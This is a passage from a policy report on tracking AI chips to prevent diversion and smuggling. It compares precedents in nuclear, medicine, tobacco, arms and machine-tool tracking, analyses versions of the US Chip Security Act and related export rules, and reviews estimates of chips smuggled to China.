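An evader can divide a cluster into sites too small for satellites to detect. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could let groups of about 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. At 1.5 kW each, 5,000 H100s draw 7.5 MW, less than any site that Clymer's program is known to have recognised. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips through the supply chain more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

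Splitting a cluster of 100,000 chips into twenty sites of 5,000 requires twenty buildings, power supplies, sets of deliveries and maintenance teams, and network links good enough to keep the training run going. It also increases the number of people who could reveal the project. If each site had a 3% chance of discovery in any year, independently of the others, investigators would have an 84% chance of finding at least one within three years, compared with 9% for a single site with the same annual risk. Finding one would expose only 5% of the chips, but its invoices, staff and network connections could lead investigators to the rest.

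Disguising a large cluster may be cheaper than splitting it up. If the cluster were inside a declared Bitcoin mine, the mine would explain its substation, heat and steady demand for power. The owner would only need to keep inspectors out or remove the AI chips before they arrived. Moving 10,000 chips means moving 1,250 eight-chip servers, so a verifier with the right to inspect at short notice could make the disguise much riskier.

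## How nuclear material, medicines, tobacco, arms and machine tools are tracked

Nuclear inspectors have long had to look for forbidden projects hidden inside declared sites, and they missed one in Iraq during the 1980s. Governments and manufacturers also track medicines, cigarettes, weapons and machine tools after they leave the factory. These systems have run long enough for their failures to be known, and several would recur with chips.

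### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. It measures the material by weight. Its threshold for concern is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

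Each state keeps accounts for its own plants and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the reports with the plants' books and with the material itself. Their basic calculation is the material balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Plants that handle powders and liquids can never close this balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. A plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, a gap of more than 25 significant quantities. Officials blamed waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates.

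Power reactors are easier to check, because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. Chips are also numbered and can be counted, which is why the shortfall at the Malaysian data centre could be stated as exactly 215 chips. But a fuel assembly for a large reactor is about four metres long and becomes dangerously radioactive in use, whereas a thief could carry away a chip module in a rucksack.

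The IAEA relies on seals and cameras between visits. One traditional metal seal has unique marks on its inner surface, which staff photograph before use and compare when the seal comes back. Tee and Happel's chip fingerprints work on the same principle, and both methods depend on a record made before the item leaves the verifier's hands. Seals would suit chips in storage, because an inspector could test a crated server once, seal the crate, and check only the seal on later visits.

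Iraq's nuclear material accounts were correct but incomplete. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in place, but they normally had access only to agreed points in declared buildings. Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the same site and at undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access.

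The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that more than 130 states have brought into force. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, related research and production of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect particles of nuclear material for laboratory analysis.

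Laboratory analysis of samples taken in North Korea in 1992 showed that the government had misstated how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused access to two sites where inspections might have settled the question, and in 1993 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an AI agreement could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is violating the rules, or make the refusal itself a violation. For chips, this would cover an owner who neither answers challenges nor admits inspectors.

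Nuclear accounting methods would work well for declared data centres, and chips are easier to count than plutonium. The methods for finding undeclared sites would work less well. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a hall that once held a forbidden cluster may contain little more than cables after the owner removes the servers.

### Medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires a code on each package of most prescription medicines, giving the product, serial number, batch and expiry date. Each manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy sends an electronic record to the next holder and keeps its own copy. The law did not create a central registry. If someone finds a package suspicious, the regulator can request the records and the manufacturer can check the serial number.

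Congress gave the drug industry ten years, until November 2023, to trace individual packages electronically. The Food and Drug Administration delayed enforcement for another year and then granted staggered exemptions, the last of which gave small pharmacies until November 2026.

The delays came largely from connecting thousands of companies' records. Firms had to buy scanners and software, and manufacturers had to record which packages went into which case. If a case arrived with a missing or mismatched record, the wholesaler would have to set aside medicine that was probably genuine. The regulator feared that enforcing the rule too early would interrupt supplies. A chip registry would involve far fewer items and firms, but it could cause similar trouble if, for example, customs officers held 250 servers because a clerk had mistyped a serial number.

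Accurate records also don't guarantee that the contents match the label. In a lawsuit made public in January 2022, the drug company Gilead alleged that dealers had sold American pharmacies more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines over two years. Some were genuine bottles that contained the wrong pills, and they came with forged records of earlier sales. The alleged fraud resembles the use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case, but it took place before package-level tracing was fully in force, so it doesn't show how well the finished system works.

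### Tobacco

The European Union has required a unique code on every packet of cigarettes and rolling tobacco since May 2019, and on other tobacco products since May 2024. Companies scan the packets at the factory and at each warehouse until the packets leave for the first shop. Unlike the American medicines law, the EU system stores all these records in a central database, which national authorities and the European Commission can search.

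The EU did not trust cigarette makers to run the system, because several had been accused of tolerating or assisting smuggling. Bodies appointed by the member states issue the codes, and independent companies store the data. A third party supplies a device that records the production line so officials can check whether the factory applied the codes. Manufacturers pay for much of this, including the scanners that wholesalers use.

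A chip treaty could copy these arrangements. An outside body could issue the identifiers, and a recording of the factory installing each key could replace on-site inspectors.

The system has not visibly reduced the illicit cigarette trade. In annual studies commissioned by the tobacco company Philip Morris International, the accounting firm KPMG estimated the illicit share of EU consumption at about 8% in 2019 and about 9% in 2024. Tax increases, the pandemic and the sponsor's interest in the result make the comparison uncertain. One reason for the small effect is that the codes help trace legally made cigarettes diverted to the illicit market, but not cigarettes from secret factories, which never enter the system.

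Chips are better suited to unit-level codes because nobody can make a working H100 in a secret workshop. Almost every smuggled Nvidia chip is a genuine one that the company could have registered. The exception would be chips ordered from a foundry under a false name, as Huawei allegedly did with TSMC.

### Arms

The United States monitors some of the weapons it sends abroad by serial number. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons supplied from government to government, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales. Enhanced end-use monitoring applies to items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. These include night-vision devices and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

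In peacetime, American officials must check the serial number of each such item within 90 days of its arrival and once a year afterwards. They record the results in a Pentagon database and assess the security of the storage sites. BIS has no equivalent duty to check every exported chip.

The United States could not keep to this routine in Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that on 2 June 2023 checks were overdue on $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of such equipment in Ukraine, or 59% by value. American staff had left the country just before the invasion and could later travel only to safer areas. In March 2023 one logistics location in a neighbouring country had one American employee from the monitoring office, supported by three local staff.

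The database marked an item overdue when nobody had recorded a check in time, so an overdue item was not necessarily missing. Ukrainian forces had also not always reported missiles they had fired. The inspector general did not investigate whether items had been diverted.

The records were also wrong for reasons unrelated to danger at the front. In February 2023, the database was missing more than half of Ukraine's Stinger gripstocks, the reusable part that launches the missile. Staff added some of them 7 to 15 months after delivery. An Air Force office that supplied missiles did not know it was supposed to report serial numbers.

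Some weapons came from allies with American permission, including 32 in a sample of 174 items. The monitoring staff did not always hear about these transfers, so the database could still list a missile under the ally that had given it away. A chip registry would have the same error if a reseller in Singapore shipped a server onwards and nobody updated the record of who held it.

Barcode scanners and a rule change that let Ukrainian forces report their own checks helped reduce the share of items overdue for a check from 87% in February 2023 to 56% that July. In the sample of 174 items, American staff had checked 36% and Ukrainian forces 42%, leaving 22% unchecked. Ukrainian forces had only ten scanners, all at logistics sites away from the front.

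Self-reporting is more credible for chips than for missiles. Scanning a missile's barcode proves only that someone scanned the code, which could be on a copied label. Attestation by the chip itself would remove that doubt, provided the verifier ruled out a reply forwarded from a chip elsewhere.

By the second quarter of 2026 the Pentagon had not identified credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the weapons supplied to Ukraine, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026). This does not prove that the monitoring worked, because inspectors may miss diversion of items they have not checked, and the Pentagon doesn't count battlefield capture as illicit diversion. The State Department's law-enforcement bureau, which supplies separate aid, also had too few staff to monitor a growing number of items and had been without an outside monitoring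 contractor since March 2023.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) describes a similar backlog in Israel. Press accounts agree that a key measure fell from 69% before the Gaza war to 44% in November 2024, but they differ on what it measured. Noury (2025) describes it as the share of monitored items for which the Pentagon kept records. The Dayton Daily News describes it as the share of items available for inspection that had up-to-date checks. If the second description is right, the figure leaves out items that inspectors could not reach, so the share of all items with current checks could be lower than 44%. A chip registry should report how many chips it could not check, as well as how many failed.

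### Machine tools

Machine tools are computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts. The most precise ones can make components for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so Japan and other countries control their export. Some Japanese manufacturers build location controls into their machines, and these controls are the closest precedent for location verification in AI chips.

DMG MORI fits all its machines with satellite-positioning devices that detect relocation. As its *Export Control* explains, an authorised employee first registers the coordinates of the installation site and the name of the colleague who will visit. That colleague takes a second reading on site and unlocks the machine only if it matches the registered coordinates. If the machine is moved without authorisation, it stays deactivated. DMG MORI intends the system to prevent misuse after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy,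 both of which can also leave gaps in a chip's custody record.

Mazak, another Japanese manufacturer, uses a simpler rule. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, if a machine is moved, a detector keeps it from restarting until Mazak supplies a new code. The president of Mazak's American company acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with the detectors.

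The locks work alongside legal promises that buyers make to Japan's trade ministry. Buyers may need the ministry's consent to resell a machine, move it to another site or export it (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan*, 2024). The promises last until the buyer sells or scraps the machine, and a company that breaks them may lose service on its other machines too (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2024). Nvidia could make a similar threat to a cloud company with thousands of chips.

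DMG MORI's account gives no figures for how often its locks have stopped a diverted machine, so it does not show how effective they are. Relocation detectors also cannot detect fraud that happens before installation. In 2008 Japanese authorities raided the manufacturer Horkos on suspicion of exporting machine tools under false descriptions. Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008) reports that the company allegedly declared them as less capable models that did not need a licence. A machine exported this way could stay at its declared location and never trigger a relocation detector.

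The DMG MORI procedure would be easiest to copy for a large liquid-cooled rack, because specialists have to install it. A specialist could take a position reading outside the building and run attestation on all 72 chips in the rack, so the verifier would not depend on the owner's antenna. This would establish the rack's starting location, and the verifier could then use timed replies to check whether it had moved.

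Locking chips after every move would cause more difficulty than locking machine tools, because a machine tool may stay in one place for years, while a data centre would need a new code after every routine repair that moved a chip module. A detector fitted to the server would avoid this problem but would not detect the removal of modules. A lock would also give the manufacturer power over equipment it had already sold, which is a political as well as a technical problem.

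### How chips compare

| | What the verifier counts | Who holds the data | How it is checked | What failed | What carries over to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Weight of material; numbered fuel assemblies | The state and the IAEA | Inspections, measurements, seals, cameras | Inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared programme | Site balances, seals, a threshold agreed in advance |
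| Medicines (US) | Packages | Each company in the chain | Electronic records, serial-number checks | Repeated delays; forged papers in the Gilead case | Gradual introduction, tolerance for clerical errors |
| Tobacco (EU) | Packets | Independent data companies and a central database | Scans from factory to the last stop before the shop | No visible fall in illicit trade | Identifiers issued by an outside body |
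| Arms (US) | Serial-numbered weapons | The Pentagon | Checks by officials or the recipient's forces | Overdue checks, missing records | Deadlines for a first and an annual check |
| Machine tools | Individual machines | Manufacturer; trade ministry | Position readings, movement detectors | False export descriptions | A check at installation, loss of service after a breach |

AI chips are unusually easy to register. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 19 million of the AI chips that Epoch AI counts, whereas the EU's tobacco system handles billions of packets a year. Each chip is also worth far more than a packet of cigarettes, so a check costing a few dollars a year would add little to its price. Unlike a missile or a bottle of pills, a recent chip can identify itself over a network without an in-person inspection.

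Chips are harder to keep in place than machine tools because they are small and easy to resell. A large machine tool can weigh several tonnes and needs careful installation, while a chip module will run in any compatible server. A buyer in another country can therefore quickly put a diverted chip to use.

Chips also become obsolete quickly, and Epoch expects them to last only three to six years. This limits how long a registry has to follow them, whereas plutonium stays usable in weapons for thousands of years. But it also makes frequent checks more important. If inspectors checked chips once a year, as American officials are supposed to check Stinger missiles, someone who diverted a chip just after a check could use it for between a sixth and a third of its working life before the next one. The IAEA's schedule for separated plutonium would suit chips better, since the agency aims to detect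 the diversion of a significant quantity within about a month.

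## American legislation on chip location and the industry's response

No American law yet requires exporters to know where an AI chip is after the sale, but the Chip Security Act would. Lawmakers agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. As of 4 December, they had not released the final text.

A chip-location law has to specify which chips it covers, which kinds of checks satisfy it, when its requirements begin, who must report a problem, and which features, such as remote shut-off, it leaves out. The bill's sponsors have revised these terms several times since 2025, mostly by giving exporters more ways to comply and the Commerce Department more discretion.

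### How the text changed

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip have a location verification mechanism before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the time allowed and listed several ways to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment to the House's defence bill, this time with a Commerce Department study as the first step.

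| Version | Deadline for the requirement | What would satisfy it | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | A mechanism that verifies location | Techniques must be feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment |
| July 2025 draft | One year | On-site audits, a company's certification, pings, or another method Commerce accepts | The same |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | About four options, including audits and pings; Commerce chooses | Also "to the maximum extent practicable" |
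| June 2026 amendment | One year, with a report on possible mechanisms due after 210 days | Audits, certification, pings, or other methods and combinations | Only as far as the report's recommendations support it |
| Final defence bill, as Eastland describes it | Not yet public | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Not yet public |

#### Which chips

All versions define covered chips mainly by their export classification, which includes the A100 as well as the newest products. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, but only those that companies design or market for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, and it would probably exclude gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, even though a buyer can install several in one server. The amendment does not apply to chips inside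 the United States.

The duty applies to re-exports and in-country transfers as well as first exports, so the law would reach some chips that companies have already sold. If a Singaporean company bought H100s in 2024 and resold them to another Singaporean company after the rule took effect, the chips would need a security mechanism. The rule would not apply if the first company kept them. A foreign dealer would be responsible for the resale, and BIS finds such companies the hardest to police.

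#### What counts as a check

The May bill would have been very hard to apply to the A100, which cannot sign a timed challenge. The later texts avoid the problem by letting an auditor count the chips instead.

Certification by the chips' holder would suit large American cloud companies. Under the June amendment, an American company or its subsidiary could periodically confirm that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that the company kept continuous and secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", but they are written assurances from the company, not cryptographic attestations. This arrangement is reasonable for a data centre in Malaysia that Microsoft owns and runs, since Microsoft has far more to lose from a false statement than it could gain from selling a few chips.

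The amendment also opens certification to any other company that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a Japanese or French cloud provider. But the condition about secure control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign company would have to meet it. Commerce could settle this in its rule.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, makes a more basic criticism of the audits. The committee text calls only for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can prepare. The replica servers in the Super Micro case show how thorough that preparation can be. Rehman is right that the text does not require surprise audits, but it does not prevent them. Commerce could require audits at short notice, or use the category of "other mechanisms,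 or combinations of mechanisms" to require random recalls.

Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and by company. It might accept certification from the largest American cloud companies, require pings from neoclouds in Malaysia, and send auditors to dealers with older chips. That would put the most demanding checks where diversion is most likely, but it would also give every company a reason to lobby for the easiest category.

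#### How long it would take

If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, these would be the latest dates allowed under the two texts by Huizenga.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms | No such step | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | No such step | 27 September 2027 |
| The requirement begins | 29 June 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
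| Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require those mechanisms | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 |

The extra six months before the requirement begins matter more because AI computing power is growing so quickly. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow by about 98 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2027. Many of those chips would stay in the United States, but the exported ones could leave without any location verification mechanism.

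Both texts limit the initial requirement to techniques feasible on the date of enactment, so stronger mechanisms could not be required until the second stage. Some chips exported in 2027 would wear out before then. The May bill would have made Commerce require any stronger mechanism it judged appropriate, while the June amendment only allows Commerce to do so.

Rehman thinks the deadlines are far too long and assumes, without evidence, that pressure from chipmakers extended them. Rehman also notes that the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner. There are good reasons for some delay. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have only 95 days after proposing a rule to collect comments, answer them, make allowances for countries that restrict the export of data, and finish the rule. The medicine-tracing law gave companies ten years and still needed extensions.

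A more serious weakness of the June amendment is that the strength of its requirement depends on what Commerce recommends in its own report. The committee text told Commerce to do as much as was practicable. Under the amendment, if Commerce wanted a light rule, it could recommend annual audits and then comply with its own recommendation.

#### Reporting and records

The May bill would have required licence holders to report diversion or tampering only when they had credible information about it. This duty is narrow, because an exporter that never looks for such information will seldom have any to report.

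The June amendment only allows Commerce to impose a reporting duty, but the duty it describes is broader. Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding for an innocent reason could therefore trigger a report. A large exporter might have to resolve or report hundreds of such cases unless the rule let owners declare planned downtime in advance.

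Every version would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip, its location and its current end user, a power that BIS now lacks in any general form. The May bill would have let Commerce demand information for this record only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in the chips' design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. Commerce could require Nvidia to provide serial numbers and distributors to name their customers, which together would form the core of a registry. But Commerce would not have to use the power, and the amendment provides no money for doing so.

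#### Features the law leaves out

Under the amendment, the law may not be read as directing Commerce to require, among other things, a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or physical changes to hardware for location verification. Chip manufacturers have no duties unless they also design the chips.

This clause is weaker than a ban. Read literally, it means only that the new law would not compel Commerce to require such features, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers. It is still a large change from the May bill, which ordered Commerce to study how to verify what chips compute and how to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. The June amendment drops both studies.

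### How the bill reached the defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, every year for half a century, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to it. The Senate's version gained chip-security language in July 2026, and the full House had passed its own version by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House bill with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Negotiators then had to reconcile the two.

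Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the reinstatement added momentum to a campaign that already had bipartisan support. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed chip restrictions in the final bill.

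Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made minimal changes to the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips elsewhere. The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

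The three measures cover different parts of the problem. A location check cannot detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, and a ban on sales does nothing about chips that a smuggler has already obtained. Supporters sometimes oversimplify the measures. The June amendment covers only data-centre AI chips, and an audit could replace the tag, but Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the Chip Security Act as the principle that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

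The agreement does not guarantee that the bill will become law. The year before, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese customers for advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang said at the hearing that the highest-end chips should go to American companies and that he did not recall calling the act "detrimental" to the United States.

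The Chip Security Act has now survived the stage at which the administration usually asks for final changes. The House and Senate still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. If this does not happen before the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce the act. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, and several of their senators have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip policy.

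### What BIS's November rule requires

BIS acted on its own while Congress negotiated. On 16 November it filed an interim final rule on remote access that also tightened controls on sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, so a tracking requirement would be most useful there. But BIS summarises the rule as licence requirements, reports and checks on customers, and the law firms' accounts describe no duty to verify where chips are.

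The nearest equivalent is the reporting condition for unlicensed sales to American-owned companies in those countries. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the exporter has to report monthly, whereas BIS used to ask approved data centres for inventories every six months. But an exporter that has no way to check the chips after delivery cannot tell BIS whether they have moved.

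The rule could lead to tracking through export licence conditions. BIS could already require timed location checks from a neocloud in Johor, for example, without any new law. The Chip Security Act would apply this requirement to all foreign countries, so Commerce would not have to negotiate it one licence at a time.

The rule should also produce some information about who holds and uses chips. Overseas data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Holland & Knight says BIS now interprets an older control more broadly than some companies did, and the firm advises companies in breach to report themselves. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, which would give governments that want to avoid these measures a reason to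 let inspectors in.

Whether Commerce uses powers like these depends partly on who runs it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Commerce has also faced criticism over Megaspeed. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and on 23 November it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American goods. Lawmakers who distrust the department have reason to prefer the May bill's fixed duties to the June amendment's options.

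### Is the mandate feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, called the mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The evidence for each claim is different.

The claim that location verification is untested is largely fair, because nobody has published a test of a complete system against an owner trying to deceive it. A law requiring such a system on every exported chip within 180 days would have meant testing it on customers.

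The industry's objection that the mandate may be infeasible is much weaker against the later versions, which limit Commerce to feasible techniques and allow in-person chip counts. Large-scale audits may be slow and expensive, but companies already know how to do them. The objection therefore applies mainly to compulsory pings for all chips, which the texts since July 2025 would not require by themselves.

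Many people who comment on the feasibility of location verification have money at stake. Location-technology companies, which backed the bill in June 2026, know the technology well but could sell the systems the law would require. Chipmakers have the opposite interest, because they would have to write the firmware, answer for the results and explain the checks to customers. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says that Nvidia has privately conceded that location verification is feasible. His second-hand account can't settle the question, and Nvidia's public actions since then are better evidence.

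### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds on 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing. After the hearing, the company promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology" that can track processors for government audits.

The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible in principle, since Nvidia would be unlikely to make software a condition of sale if its customers could not run it. But the requirement shows only that the company can enrol machines and collect data from them, not that it can detect a false location.

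| | Nvidia's requirement | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Neoclouds outside the United States that buy from Nvidia | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip abroad |
| Makers covered | Nvidia | All makers of covered chips |
| Method | Fleet Intelligence | Audits, certification, pings or other accepted methods |
| Who can change it | Nvidia | Congress, and Commerce within the law's limits |
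| Consequence of a breach | Loss of supplies or service | Penalties under export-control law |

Nvidia's requirement does not cover universities, companies that run their own servers, or dealers. The Chinese universities that C4ADS identified obtained their chips through contractors, so a condition on neoclouds would not have applied to those sales. It would probably have covered Megaspeed, which was a major customer and ran data centres.

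Much now depends on whether Commerce would accept Fleet Intelligence as a sufficient mechanism. Under the June amendment, Fleet Intelligence could qualify as a ping-based system if Nvidia used trusted landmark servers, or under the general category if Commerce found that it could "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. The final bill may be more permissive, since Eastland's description of it mentions "inventory monitoring".

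If Commerce accepted Nvidia's software as it stands, the law would mostly extend the company's present policy to more customers. Compliance would cost little, but an owner could still enter a false site. If Commerce required timed replies that only the registered chip could sign, Nvidia would have to write new firmware, and the reported location would be much harder to falsify. In either case, AMD and other makers would need equivalent systems or audits. The rule, which Nvidia had opposed, might give it an advantage over smaller competitors.

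### Costs and lost sales

Pings cost little per chip, even on the highest published estimate. An audit has a large fixed cost, so it costs more per chip at smaller sites. If a visit cost $20,000, a data centre with 10,000 chips would pay $2 a chip, while a university with a single eight-chip server would pay $2,500 a chip, about a tenth of the price of an H100.

A rule that relied on audits would burden small buyers most and encourage exporters to stop serving them. Exempting small buyers would create a loophole, because smugglers also use small orders. Software checks with occasional random recalls would make more sense for small buyers. The largest cost may be the staff who follow up on chips that stop reporting.

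The argument about lost sales is that foreign customers may avoid chips that report to an American company or agency. To address this, the June amendment would require Commerce to compare American and foreign chips every year. Commerce could waive the chip requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers could not deal with the competing foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

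All the conditions must be met at once, so the waiver would be difficult to use honestly. The July 2025 draft instead let Commerce first try to bring foreign competitors' chips under American control through the rule on products made with American technology, and allowed a waiver only if that failed. Both versions treat foreign chips as the problem, which is reasonable because a customer could not escape the requirement by switching from Nvidia to AMD.

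Few customers could currently avoid tracking by buying elsewhere, because Huawei, the main foreign alternative, supplies little of the world's computing power. That could change by 2030, and tracking might help persuade some governments to buy less capable chips, though it would probably be one reason among several, including the licence requirements that already apply.

Most of Nvidia's lost sales to China result from existing controls and the AI Overwatch Act, which keep its better chips out of the country. The Chip Security Act would not prohibit any sale. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors not to expect any more revenue from there.

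Huizenga answers the competitiveness argument by saying that tracking could increase sales. In his May 2025 bill, he expressed the hope that tracking would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. The June amendment requires Commerce to recommend ways of relaxing controls for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require the department to adopt its recommendations. Since BIS's November rule, a faster licence for tracked chips would be quite valuable to a Malaysian or Brazilian buyer.

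Nvidia's own policy will soon provide some evidence on whether buyers will reject monitored chips. If overseas neoclouds keep ordering at the same rate after having to install Fleet Intelligence, that would suggest they won't, at least while demand is high. If orders shift to AMD, which has not announced a similar requirement, that would show a cost to Nvidia but not to the American industry as a whole, and would be an argument for applying one rule to every chipmaker.

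## What tracking adds to the detection of smuggling

Tracking is worth paying for only if it finds diversion that other methods miss or find too late. That depends partly on how much diversion there is. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed a long supply chain ending with "our customers' customers' customer". The dispute is now mostly over how many chips smugglers have taken and who should have noticed.

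### How many chips reach China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but that the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. CNAS based its assumptions about order sizes and numbers of front companies on press reports where it could.

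CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have been advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. For 2024 alone, Epoch estimates 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure, but Epoch used part of CNAS's model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

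Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up alleged diversions, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the estimated sales per dealer. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch blended the two.

The export-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch assumes 25% in its central case, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators knew of 130,000 chips that had reached China, the true total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. A registry would help to reduce this uncertainty because missing chips would be counted whether or not anyone had investigated their owners.

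The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of allegations, and neither has gone to trial.

The newest estimate is higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, as of November 2026. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number of chips, but Tom's Hardware estimates 1.5 to 2.1 million GPUs by dividing the total power by the power rating of the chip alone. If SemiAnalysis was counting the power of whole data centres, at about 1.5 kW per H100, the number would be closer to one million H100s.

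Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Legal trade may explain some of it. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination, so an ordinary server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

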